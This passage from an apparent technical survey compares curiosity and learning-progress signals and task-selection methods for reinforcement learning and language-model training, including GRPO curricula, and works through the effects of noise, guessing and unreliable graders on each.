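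These tests measure how widely the agent explores, which doesn't necessarily improve its return. To measure return, Hou and colleagues trained agents on Atari games in which some idle actions showed random photographs. With the photographs, LPM's score fell by 3.9% on Space Invaders and 4.7% on Up'n Down, while the method that did best on Space Invaders without them lost its entire score. On Montezuma's Revenge, LPM earned points within 20 million steps, and RND took at least twice as long. The bonus therefore seems to help agents find rewards, but an agent can earn it equally well from things unrelated to reward, such as blinking lights.

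### The slope of the return curve

In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017), a teacher algorithm picks one of several tasks for a student to train on. The teacher's reward is the student's new score minus its score the last time it practised that task. In reinforcement learning, the score is the episodic return. If all scores start at zero, the teacher's total reward equals the sum of the student's final scores on all tasks.

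"Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning" tests four ways to estimate the slope of each task's learning curve. The Online algorithm keeps a running average of the changes in score. The Naive algorithm practises one task several times in a row and fits a straight line to the scores. The Window algorithm fits a line to a task's latest scores, even if other tasks were practised in between. The Sampling algorithm stores recent score changes for each task, draws one at random from each task's store and picks the task with the largest draw.

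While the student learns a new task, it may forget an old one, whose score then has a negative slope. All four algorithms therefore use the absolute value of the slope or change, so the student practices tasks with falling scores as much as tasks with rising ones. Using absolute values helped almost every algorithm when a network learned to add numbers of up to nine digits, and these versions reached 99% accuracy in fewer steps than the best hand-made curriculum. When the lengths of the two numbers varied separately, the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat, and choosing tasks uniformly also worked well.

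Matiisen and colleagues also trained an agent to cross up to four rooms in Minecraft, with walls and lava in between. An agent that practised only the hardest maze made no progress, and one that practised all five tasks equally learned slowly. The Window algorithm matched a carefully tuned curriculum. However, there were only three runs, and the researchers discarded some unsuccessful ones.

Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, compared counting both increases and decreases in success rate with counting increases alone. They trained an agent to obtain any of 107 Minecraft items on request, using an algorithm that picked items whose success rate was changing. When only increases counted, the agent repeatedly forgot and rediscovered a large share of the items it had learned to obtain. Counting decreases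 as well prevented this, and the agent ended with a success rate above 5% on 82 of the items. They ran each version only once, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but reported that runs varied little.

Of the signals in this section, the slope of the return is closest to learning progress. But it measures the policy the agent trains with, which may explore more than the evaluation policy. It is also less suited to choosing among modulations than among tasks. In the earlier two-arm example, using the slope would credit the greedy arm with a gain of 200 that came from the exploratory arm's data.

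### How noise produces a slope

Absolute values bring back part of the problem with static. Suppose that a task's score has no trend, only noise with a standard deviation of σ, and that an algorithm subtracts the average of n older scores from the average of n newer ones. Each average has a variance of σ²/n. Their errors are independent, so subtracting the averages adds the variances:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x_{\text{new}} - \bar x_{\text{old}}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}$$

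The difference itself averages zero, but its absolute value does not. For roughly normal noise, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\bar x_{\text{new}} - \bar x_{\text{old}}\right| = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}} \approx \frac{1.13\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

The table compares this with a real improvement of one point per episode, for scores with a standard deviation of 100.

| Episodes in each window | Average absolute change from noise alone | Real change between windows |
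|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 27 |
| 100 | 11 | 100 |

With short windows, the algorithm mostly measures noise, and the noisiest task has the largest false slope. A task with no trend and a standard deviation of 300 would show an average change of 65 points in windows of 27 episodes, so the algorithm would practice it more than a task that really improves by 27 points. Long windows reduce the false slope but take longer to show that learning has started or stopped. Kanitscheider and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a success rate measured over 200 attempts at a time. By the formula above, a constant success rate of 50% would seem to change by 4 percentage points on average between two such measurements.

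An algorithm can reduce the false slope by averaging score changes before taking the absolute value. The Online algorithm does this with a running average that gives each new change a weight of 0.1. If a task's scores have no trend and a standard deviation of 100 points, the absolute value of this running average is about 8 points. Averaging the absolute changes instead gives 113 points, and more data will not reduce that number. The Sampling algorithm also takes the absolute value of a single change. It did well at addition, where each score came from a large validation set, but the score from a single game episode is far noisier.

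Absolute changes also need not add up to the net change in score. If a score rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again, the signed changes add up to 1 and the absolute changes to 3. Making the student forget would therefore increase the sum for an algorithm that maximised absolute changes.

### Changes in parameters

A learner's parameters are available after every update, so measuring how far they move takes no evaluation episodes. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2020) uses a deliberately simple problem to compare this signal with other rewards for learning. Each action samples one of several sources, and a separate learner predicts each source's average. After a sample with prediction error δ, the learner for that source moves its prediction by αδ, where α is the step size. The weight-change reward is the size of this move, α|δ|.

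The first problem has four sources. One is constant, two are noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and one drifts at random with a variance of 0.1 per step. A good agent samples all four at first and then mostly the drifting one, because it is the only source about which there is always more to learn.

Weight change works as a signal only if the learner stops reacting to noise. With a fixed step size, the prediction for a noisy source keeps moving around the correct value, so the agent keeps earning reward. Linke and colleagues therefore also tested learners with Autostep, an algorithm that raises the step size while successive errors have the same sign and lowers it when the signs alternate. A short calculation of the average reward per sample, assuming that the agent samples the source at every step, shows how much difference this makes.

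| Step size | Noisy source | Drifting source |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 for both | 0.082 | 0.058 |
| Adapted, 0.01 for the noisy source and 0.5 for the drifting one | 0.008 | 0.146 |

In the experiments too, the noisy sources distracted the agent when step sizes were fixed. With Autostep, the agent came to prefer the drifting source, and the average prediction error was 0.108, the lowest for any reward tested, though two others came within 0.002. Over 400 runs on a harder problem with eight sources, weight change did better than random choice and every other reward.

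The fall in error was a much worse signal. Linke and colleagues tested an absolute version of Oudeyer and colleagues' measure with twelve combinations of window length and overlap. Only one combination, with a window of 1,000 samples, produced the right behaviour with fixed step sizes, and none did with Autostep. Slower learners made the signal easier to detect because their errors stayed large for longer, but the signal is meant to help the agent learn quickly.

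They conclude that researchers should improve the learners and keep the reward simple. The problem they study has no states and no return, so the result only concerns prediction accuracy. In a game, rewarding weight change would also reward an agent for forgetting and for network updates that don't affect its choice of actions.

### Gradient-Momentum Coupling

*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) uses the direction of parameter changes to separate learning from noise, because their size does not show whether successive changes go the same way. A sample's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the parameters, and momentum is a running average of past gradients. Momentum builds up when the pushes on a parameter all go the same way, while random pushes mostly cancel.

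For a sample x, the Gradient-Momentum Coupling (GMC) is

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\frac{g_i(x)\, m_i}{s_i}\right|$$

where d is the number of parameters, g_i is the sample's gradient for parameter i and m_i is the momentum. The scale s_i is the running average of squared gradients, with a lower limit that depends on the size of the parameter. It stops parameters with large gradients from dominating the sum. The momentum comes only from earlier batches, so a sample is never compared with itself.

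Noise doesn't cancel completely, because the formula takes absolute values. Each new batch has a weight of 0.001 in the momentum. If a parameter's gradient is +1 or −1 at random, the momentum has an average absolute value of about 0.018. This false signal is about 2% of the real signal from a gradient that is always +1, which gives a momentum of 1.

Blad and colleagues tested GMC on an image classifier, with a bandit-like agent choosing which of four groups of images to train on. In the noise test, the labels in three groups were partly random and changed every time. An agent that sought large prediction errors trained mostly on the noisiest group, while the agent using GMC spread its choices almost evenly. In the curriculum test, the labels were scrambled once and then fixed, so the classifier could memorise them. The agent using GMC seemed to prefer the groups whose error was falling fastest,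 while the error-seeking agent began with the hardest.

The table gives the total error over training, relative to choosing at random. Lower is better, and each number is an average over 20 runs. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs.

| Signal | Noise, MNIST | Noise, CIFAR-10 | Curriculum, MNIST | Curriculum, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1.13 | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
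| Size of the gradient | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Absolute change in error | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| GMC | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.01 |

Noise harms an agent that seeks errors. GMC avoids this harm, but it hardly improves on random choice. Without noise, seeking errors worked best. The absolute change in error from one pass through the data to the next also resisted noise, and it led to the same order of groups as GMC on CIFAR-10. Its choices fluctuated much more than GMC's, so GMC's main advantage here is a steadier signal.

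The evidence on return comes from MiniGrid mazes with two, three, four or six rooms and a single reward in the last one. Blad and colleagues started from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which rewards prediction errors, and replaced those errors with GMC. Over 50 runs per maze, GMC's advantage over ICM grew with the number of rooms. With six rooms, ICM was hardly better than an agent without any bonus, while the version with GMC still solved the maze. The agent sees only what is in front of it and cannot predict what will appear when it turns, so ICM kept rewarding it for turning on the spot. These experiments show that GMC beats prediction error, but they did not include LPM or the change in error, which might also beat prediction error.

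Blad and colleagues have a more general objection to measuring falls in error. A network's error sometimes stays flat for a long time while useful structure forms, then drops suddenly. It can also rise temporarily before performance improves. A signal based on the change in error would be zero in the first case and negative in the second, even though the agent should continue in both. The return behaves similarly in the building with three locked doors, where it stays at 0.20 until the agent has the last code. A signal based on changes in parameters could reward the agent for getting the first code. But GMC and the change in error mostly agreed in the classifier tests, and Blad and colleagues leave a case where the two differ to future work.

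### Learning that does not raise the return

Most of these signals would reward an agent for learning the pattern of the blinking lights, and only the slope of the return would be zero. Better learners or longer windows cannot correct the other signals, because the agent really is learning.

Rewards for change need not lead to the most informative data either. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, asked what an agent would do if it maximised such rewards perfectly. In one example, there are 16 equally likely worlds, described by four unknown bits. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never find out the fourth. If the reward is the sum of absolute changes in the probabilities of the worlds, the first option earns 1.875 and the second earns 3. The agent prefers to learn less because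 it is rewarded for every step. Information gain ranks the options correctly, at four bits and three bits, because the expected gains from successive steps add up to the expected gain from learning the same bits at once.

LPM and GMC add the signal to the agent's reward, which changes the task. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) point out that a bonus that never fades can permanently draw the policy away from the highest return. They prove that bonuses based on information gain fade to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about its environment. An absolute slope has no such guarantee, because noise keeps it positive. If a bandit instead uses the signal only to choose modulations, the agent's reward stays the same. A misleading signal then wastes episodes and may keep the agent from finding better routes, but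 it does not change which policy is best.

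## Success rates and advantages for choosing training tasks

A bandit can choose tasks as well as modulations. The agent then explores in its usual way, but its data change because it plays a different game level or answers a different math problem. As with modulations, the best task is the one that most improves the evaluation policy, but measuring that improvement takes a lot of computation.

### Prioritized Level Replay

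Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, studied games that build each level from a random seed, so that an agent can return to a level by reusing its seed. After every episode, their method scores the level by the average size of the agent's value errors:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left|\hat V_t - V(s_t)\right|$$

T is the number of steps, V is the agent's value estimate and V̂ is a better-informed estimate that uses the rewards and TD errors of the episode. The score resembles the priority in prioritised replay, but here the agent plays the level again and collects new data.

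Jiang and colleagues expect the agent's prediction errors to be largest on levels at the edge of its ability. On a level far too hard for it, every episode returns zero and the agent soon learns to predict zero. On a level it has only begun to solve, the returns keep changing and its predictions lag behind.

Like replay priorities, these scores go out of date, so the method mixes two distributions:

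$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,P_S(i) + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

P_S favours levels with high scores, c is the current episode number, and C_i is the episode in which the agent last played level i. The second term, called staleness, makes the agent more likely to return to levels it has not played recently. In the main experiments, ρ was 0.1 and P_S was proportional to one over the tenth power of a level's rank. Under P_S, the top-ranked level is therefore 1,024 times as likely to be chosen as the second, so nearly all choices based on score go to a single level until its score drops.

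Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested them on unseen levels. Their method for prioritising levels raised average test returns by 28% over uniform choice, and the gain was statistically significant on ten games. The Window algorithm of Matiisen and colleagues, which chooses levels by the slope of recent returns, gained only 3%. Prioritising levels helped only when the method used both scores and staleness. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still combines the two.

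### Deriving a signal from passes and failures

Many tasks have only two outcomes. Suppose that a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0 and the agent passes with probability p. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus p, which is 1 − p for a pass and −p for a failure. The expected absolute advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}|A| = p\,(1-p) + (1-p)\,p = 2p(1-p)$$

It peaks at 0.5 when p is one half, and it is zero when the agent always passes or always fails.

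A one-parameter policy shows how this relates to learning progress. If p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the gradient of the expected return is p(1 − p), and a small step along it with learning rate α raises the return by about α[p(1 − p)]². Absolute advantage therefore ranks such tasks correctly, but it overstates the improvement on difficult ones. At p = 0.1, absolute advantage is 36% of its maximum, while the improvement is only 13% of its maximum. In a real network, training on one task also changes performance on others, so even the ranking can be wrong.

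The success rate p also determines how often a task contributes to the reward-driven update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models on checkable answers, calculates advantages as Dang and colleagues do. It takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward for all the sampled answers to that problem, and divides by their standard deviation. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. With eight answers, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

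| True success rate | Expected absolute advantage | Groups of eight that all agree | Standard error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 92% | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 43% | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 17% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.8% | 0.18 |

The last column is √(p(1 − p)/8). Eight attempts give a rough estimate of the success rate. If a problem's true rate is 50%, the observed rate is 25% or lower, or 75% or higher, 29% of the time.

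### Regret scores and learnability

Methods for choosing levels automatically have often used regret, the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return. The best possible return is usually unknown, so practical methods approximate regret. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked two approximations. MaxMC replaces the best possible return with the highest return the agent has achieved on the level so far. Positive value loss averages the value errors, counting negative ones as zero, which makes it similar to the score of Jiang and colleagues.

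Rutherford and colleagues took a trained agent that steers a simulated robot and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. They compared two scores, MaxMC and positive value loss, with p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, which they call learnability. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability. It rose slightly with the success rate, so it favoured levels the agent could already solve. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, and was so noisy that it also gave many solved levels high scores. They suspect that the agent's value estimates were poor because the robot senses only the distances to obstacles around it.

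Their own method, Sampling For Learnability, directly measures the success rate p on each level. By default, it tries the current policy on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). The agent trains for 50 rounds on an equal mix of these and new random levels before the search repeats. In the single-robot task, all methods had similar success rates averaged over 10,000 solvable test levels, but Sampling For Learnability did better than the methods that used approximate regret when each method was evaluated on its own worst levels.

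These results are not evidence against regret itself. When Rutherford and colleagues used only solvable levels and scored them by 1 − p, which is close to true regret, the agent did about as well as it did with learnability. The same score did badly when they included impossible levels, because it gives those the highest score. Learnability gives them zero, which is an advantage when nobody knows which levels are possible.

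### Bandits over problem categories

*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses absolute advantage to choose training problems for language models. Each category of problems, such as a difficulty level, is an arm of a bandit. An arm's payoff is the average absolute advantage of the answers in its category. The bandit keeps a running average of each arm's payoffs and samples categories by a softmax over these averages. Chen and colleagues justify this payoff on the grounds that the size of the gradient is roughly proportional to the absolute advantage. As with other measures of parameter change, a large gradient need not mean a large improvement.

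Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the expected absolute advantage becomes 2√(p(1 − p)). The peak is still at p = 0.5, but a problem with p = 0.1 now gets 60% of the maximum. The division can also inflate trivial differences. On puzzles, Chen and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of 0.1 if they were correctly formatted. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and four have the right format. The rewards have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so every advantage is +1 or −1, as if half the answers had been right. The problem therefore gets the highest possible score, even though the model learns only formatting from it.

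The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters on test problems that were harder than most or all of the training problems.

| Test | 3B, random | 3B, bandit | 7B, random | 7B, bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 47.9% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 55.5% |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 28.5% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D | 31.3% | 38.1% | 43.6% | 41.8% |
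| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 13.8% | 17.5% |

The smaller model gained on all four tests, while the larger one lost slightly on two. The smaller model's gain on AIME amounts to six more correct answers out of 240, with eight answers to each of 30 problems. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the same method beat uniform choice by 14 points on Countdown but only about one point on Zebra and ARC-1D, and it lost by two points on MATH500.

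*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) selects individual questions by the variance of success and reports higher final accuracy, with up to three times fewer training steps. The step count excludes any answers the model writes only to find suitable questions. In *SPICE* (2025), one copy of a model sets problems for a second copy. Rewarding the first copy for the variance of the second's results led to an overall score of 44.9, compared with 40.7 when the reward increased with the second's failure rate.

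### The 2026 comparison

In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) tested several ways of choosing problems and tuned the learning rate for each. Selecting problems with mixed results makes the updates larger, so a rate that suits one method can handicap another. The model, Qwen3-1.7B, first answered each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times. For 51.4% of the problems, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong.

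Koyluoglu's method sorts the problems into nine bins by the number of correct answers in this first pass. For each bin, it keeps an estimate of the current standard deviation of rewards within a group, and it uses Thompson sampling to choose the bins where that deviation is largest. The estimate becomes more uncertain while a bin goes unused, so the method tries the bin again later. The table compares it with four alternatives, each trained for 250 steps of eight problems, with two runs per method. The untrained model scored 37.5%.

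| Method | Accuracy | Training groups that all agree | Answers generated per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 40.2% | 46% | 64 |
| Dropping problems with 0 or 8 correct answers | 41.2% | 18% | 64 |
| Fixed weights favouring hard but solvable problems | 41.6% | 19% | 64 |
| Thompson-sampled curriculum | 42.3% | 11% | 64 |
| DAPO (discards groups that agree and draws more) | 42.5% | 0% | 137 |

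The accuracy of a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, and the difference between two of these averages has roughly the same standard error. The adaptive method's lead over uniform choice is therefore fairly convincing, but its lead over fixed weights is not. The adaptive method beat uniform choice in seven of ten ways of dividing the batch between problems and answers, and its average lead across all ten was 0.64 points. When Koyluoglu doubled the size of the trainable adapter added to the model, the two-point lead in the table shrank to about half a point.

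The first pass over the problems also requires 303,760 answers, 19 times as many as one of these training runs generates. Koyluoglu treats the pass as a one-off step whose results many runs can reuse. DAPO needs no such pass but generates about 18,000 more answers per run than the curriculum does, so the curriculum would have to serve about 17 runs before it used fewer answers in total.

The most important result for learning progress is that the share of useless groups removed had about zero correlation with the gain in accuracy across the ten batch designs. One design removed 95.5% of these groups and gained 0.9 points, another removed 56.5% and gained 2.1, and a third removed 55% and lost 1.4. The variety of difficulty within a step predicted the gain much better, with a correlation of 0.88. But when Koyluoglu increased this variety directly, accuracy rose by much less than the correlation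 implied.

The signal also depends on a pass-or-fail reward. Koyluoglu trained a financial research agent whose reports earned partial credit, and only 1.1% of its groups had identical scores. The spread of scores was similar for most questions, so it gave little basis for choosing among them. The curriculum reached about the same final score as uniform choice with 45% as many attempts, but each method was run only once.

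### Guessing and unreliable graders

An agent that succeeds half the time may be learning or may just be lucky. Suppose the environment hides a prize behind one of two doors at random in every episode. No policy can succeed more than half the time, yet the task keeps the maximum score of 0.5 forever. Regret would be zero here if it compared the agent with the best policy that can't see where the prize is. But *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out that regret can also stay high when randomness or hidden information prevents the agent from reducing it. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic tasks.

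Guessing has the same effect on questions with a fixed set of options. A model that guesses on true-or-false questions gets the maximum score, and with four options it gets 0.375, three-quarters of the maximum. The model may eventually memorise the answer to a question that comes up often, but a large category can supply new questions indefinitely. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) notes that guessing can also earn rewards for faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right option.

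Graders introduce noise even when the problem has a definite answer. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a language model grading MATH-500 answers had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%. If such errors were independent, a problem that the model never solves would appear to have a success rate of 33.6%. Its score would be 0.45, or 89% of the maximum, and about 96% of its groups of eight would produce an update that rewards wrong answers.

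*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses how such errors affect GRPO. If the grader errs equally often in both directions, learning is still fastest at a true success rate of one half. As the error rate approaches 50%, learning speed falls to zero, while the observed success rate of every problem approaches one half, where the signal is highest.

A signal based on changes in performance would avoid some of this. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), the bandit's reward is a category's validation accuracy minus a running average of that accuracy. If the model is only guessing, this reward averages about zero once the running average has settled.

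### Old estimates and unsolved problems

Success rates change as the agent learns. If a model solved a problem in four of eight attempts and now solves it 95% of the time, the stored score is 0.5 but the true score is 0.095. In Koyluoglu's runs, the average problem came up at most 0.21 times in 250 steps, so separate estimates for each problem would rarely be updated. Pooling results in bins solves this, but a problem stays in its original bin even after the model has mastered it. This may be why the share of groups whose attempts all had the same result rose from 10.7% to 14.2% over 1,000 steps.

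Pooling can also hide differences between problems. If a model always solves half the problems in a category and never solves the rest, the average success rate is 50%, but no problem produces an update. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) therefore trains its selector to predict the spread of rewards within a group instead of the success rate. Even accurate, current estimates may not be enough to choose problems well. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) questions whether always choosing problems of intermediate difficulty leads to the best final model.

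A problem that the agent never solves scores zero, however valuable a solution would be, as with the large prize behind the three locked doors. Koyluoglu's model failed all eight attempts on 34.3% of the problems, and the curriculum almost never chose them. The model might have solved some of them with more attempts, since a model with a 5% chance of success fails eight times in a row 66% of the time. *POPE* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which a model keeps improving on easy problems but stops learning from hard ones.

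In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a graph search task that their model never solved at first. Methods with more frequent rewards, incentives for varied answers or better credit assignment all failed. Adding easier versions of the task to the training data eventually enabled the model to solve the original. The easier tasks were therefore valuable partly because they helped the model progress on a task whose success rate was still zero.

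Other remedies change the reward or give the model help. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) first rewards programs for each unit test they pass, so the model can learn before any program passes them all, and then switches to a pass-or-fail reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a teacher's guidance on a small number of unsolved problems so that some attempts succeed and ordinary training can continue.
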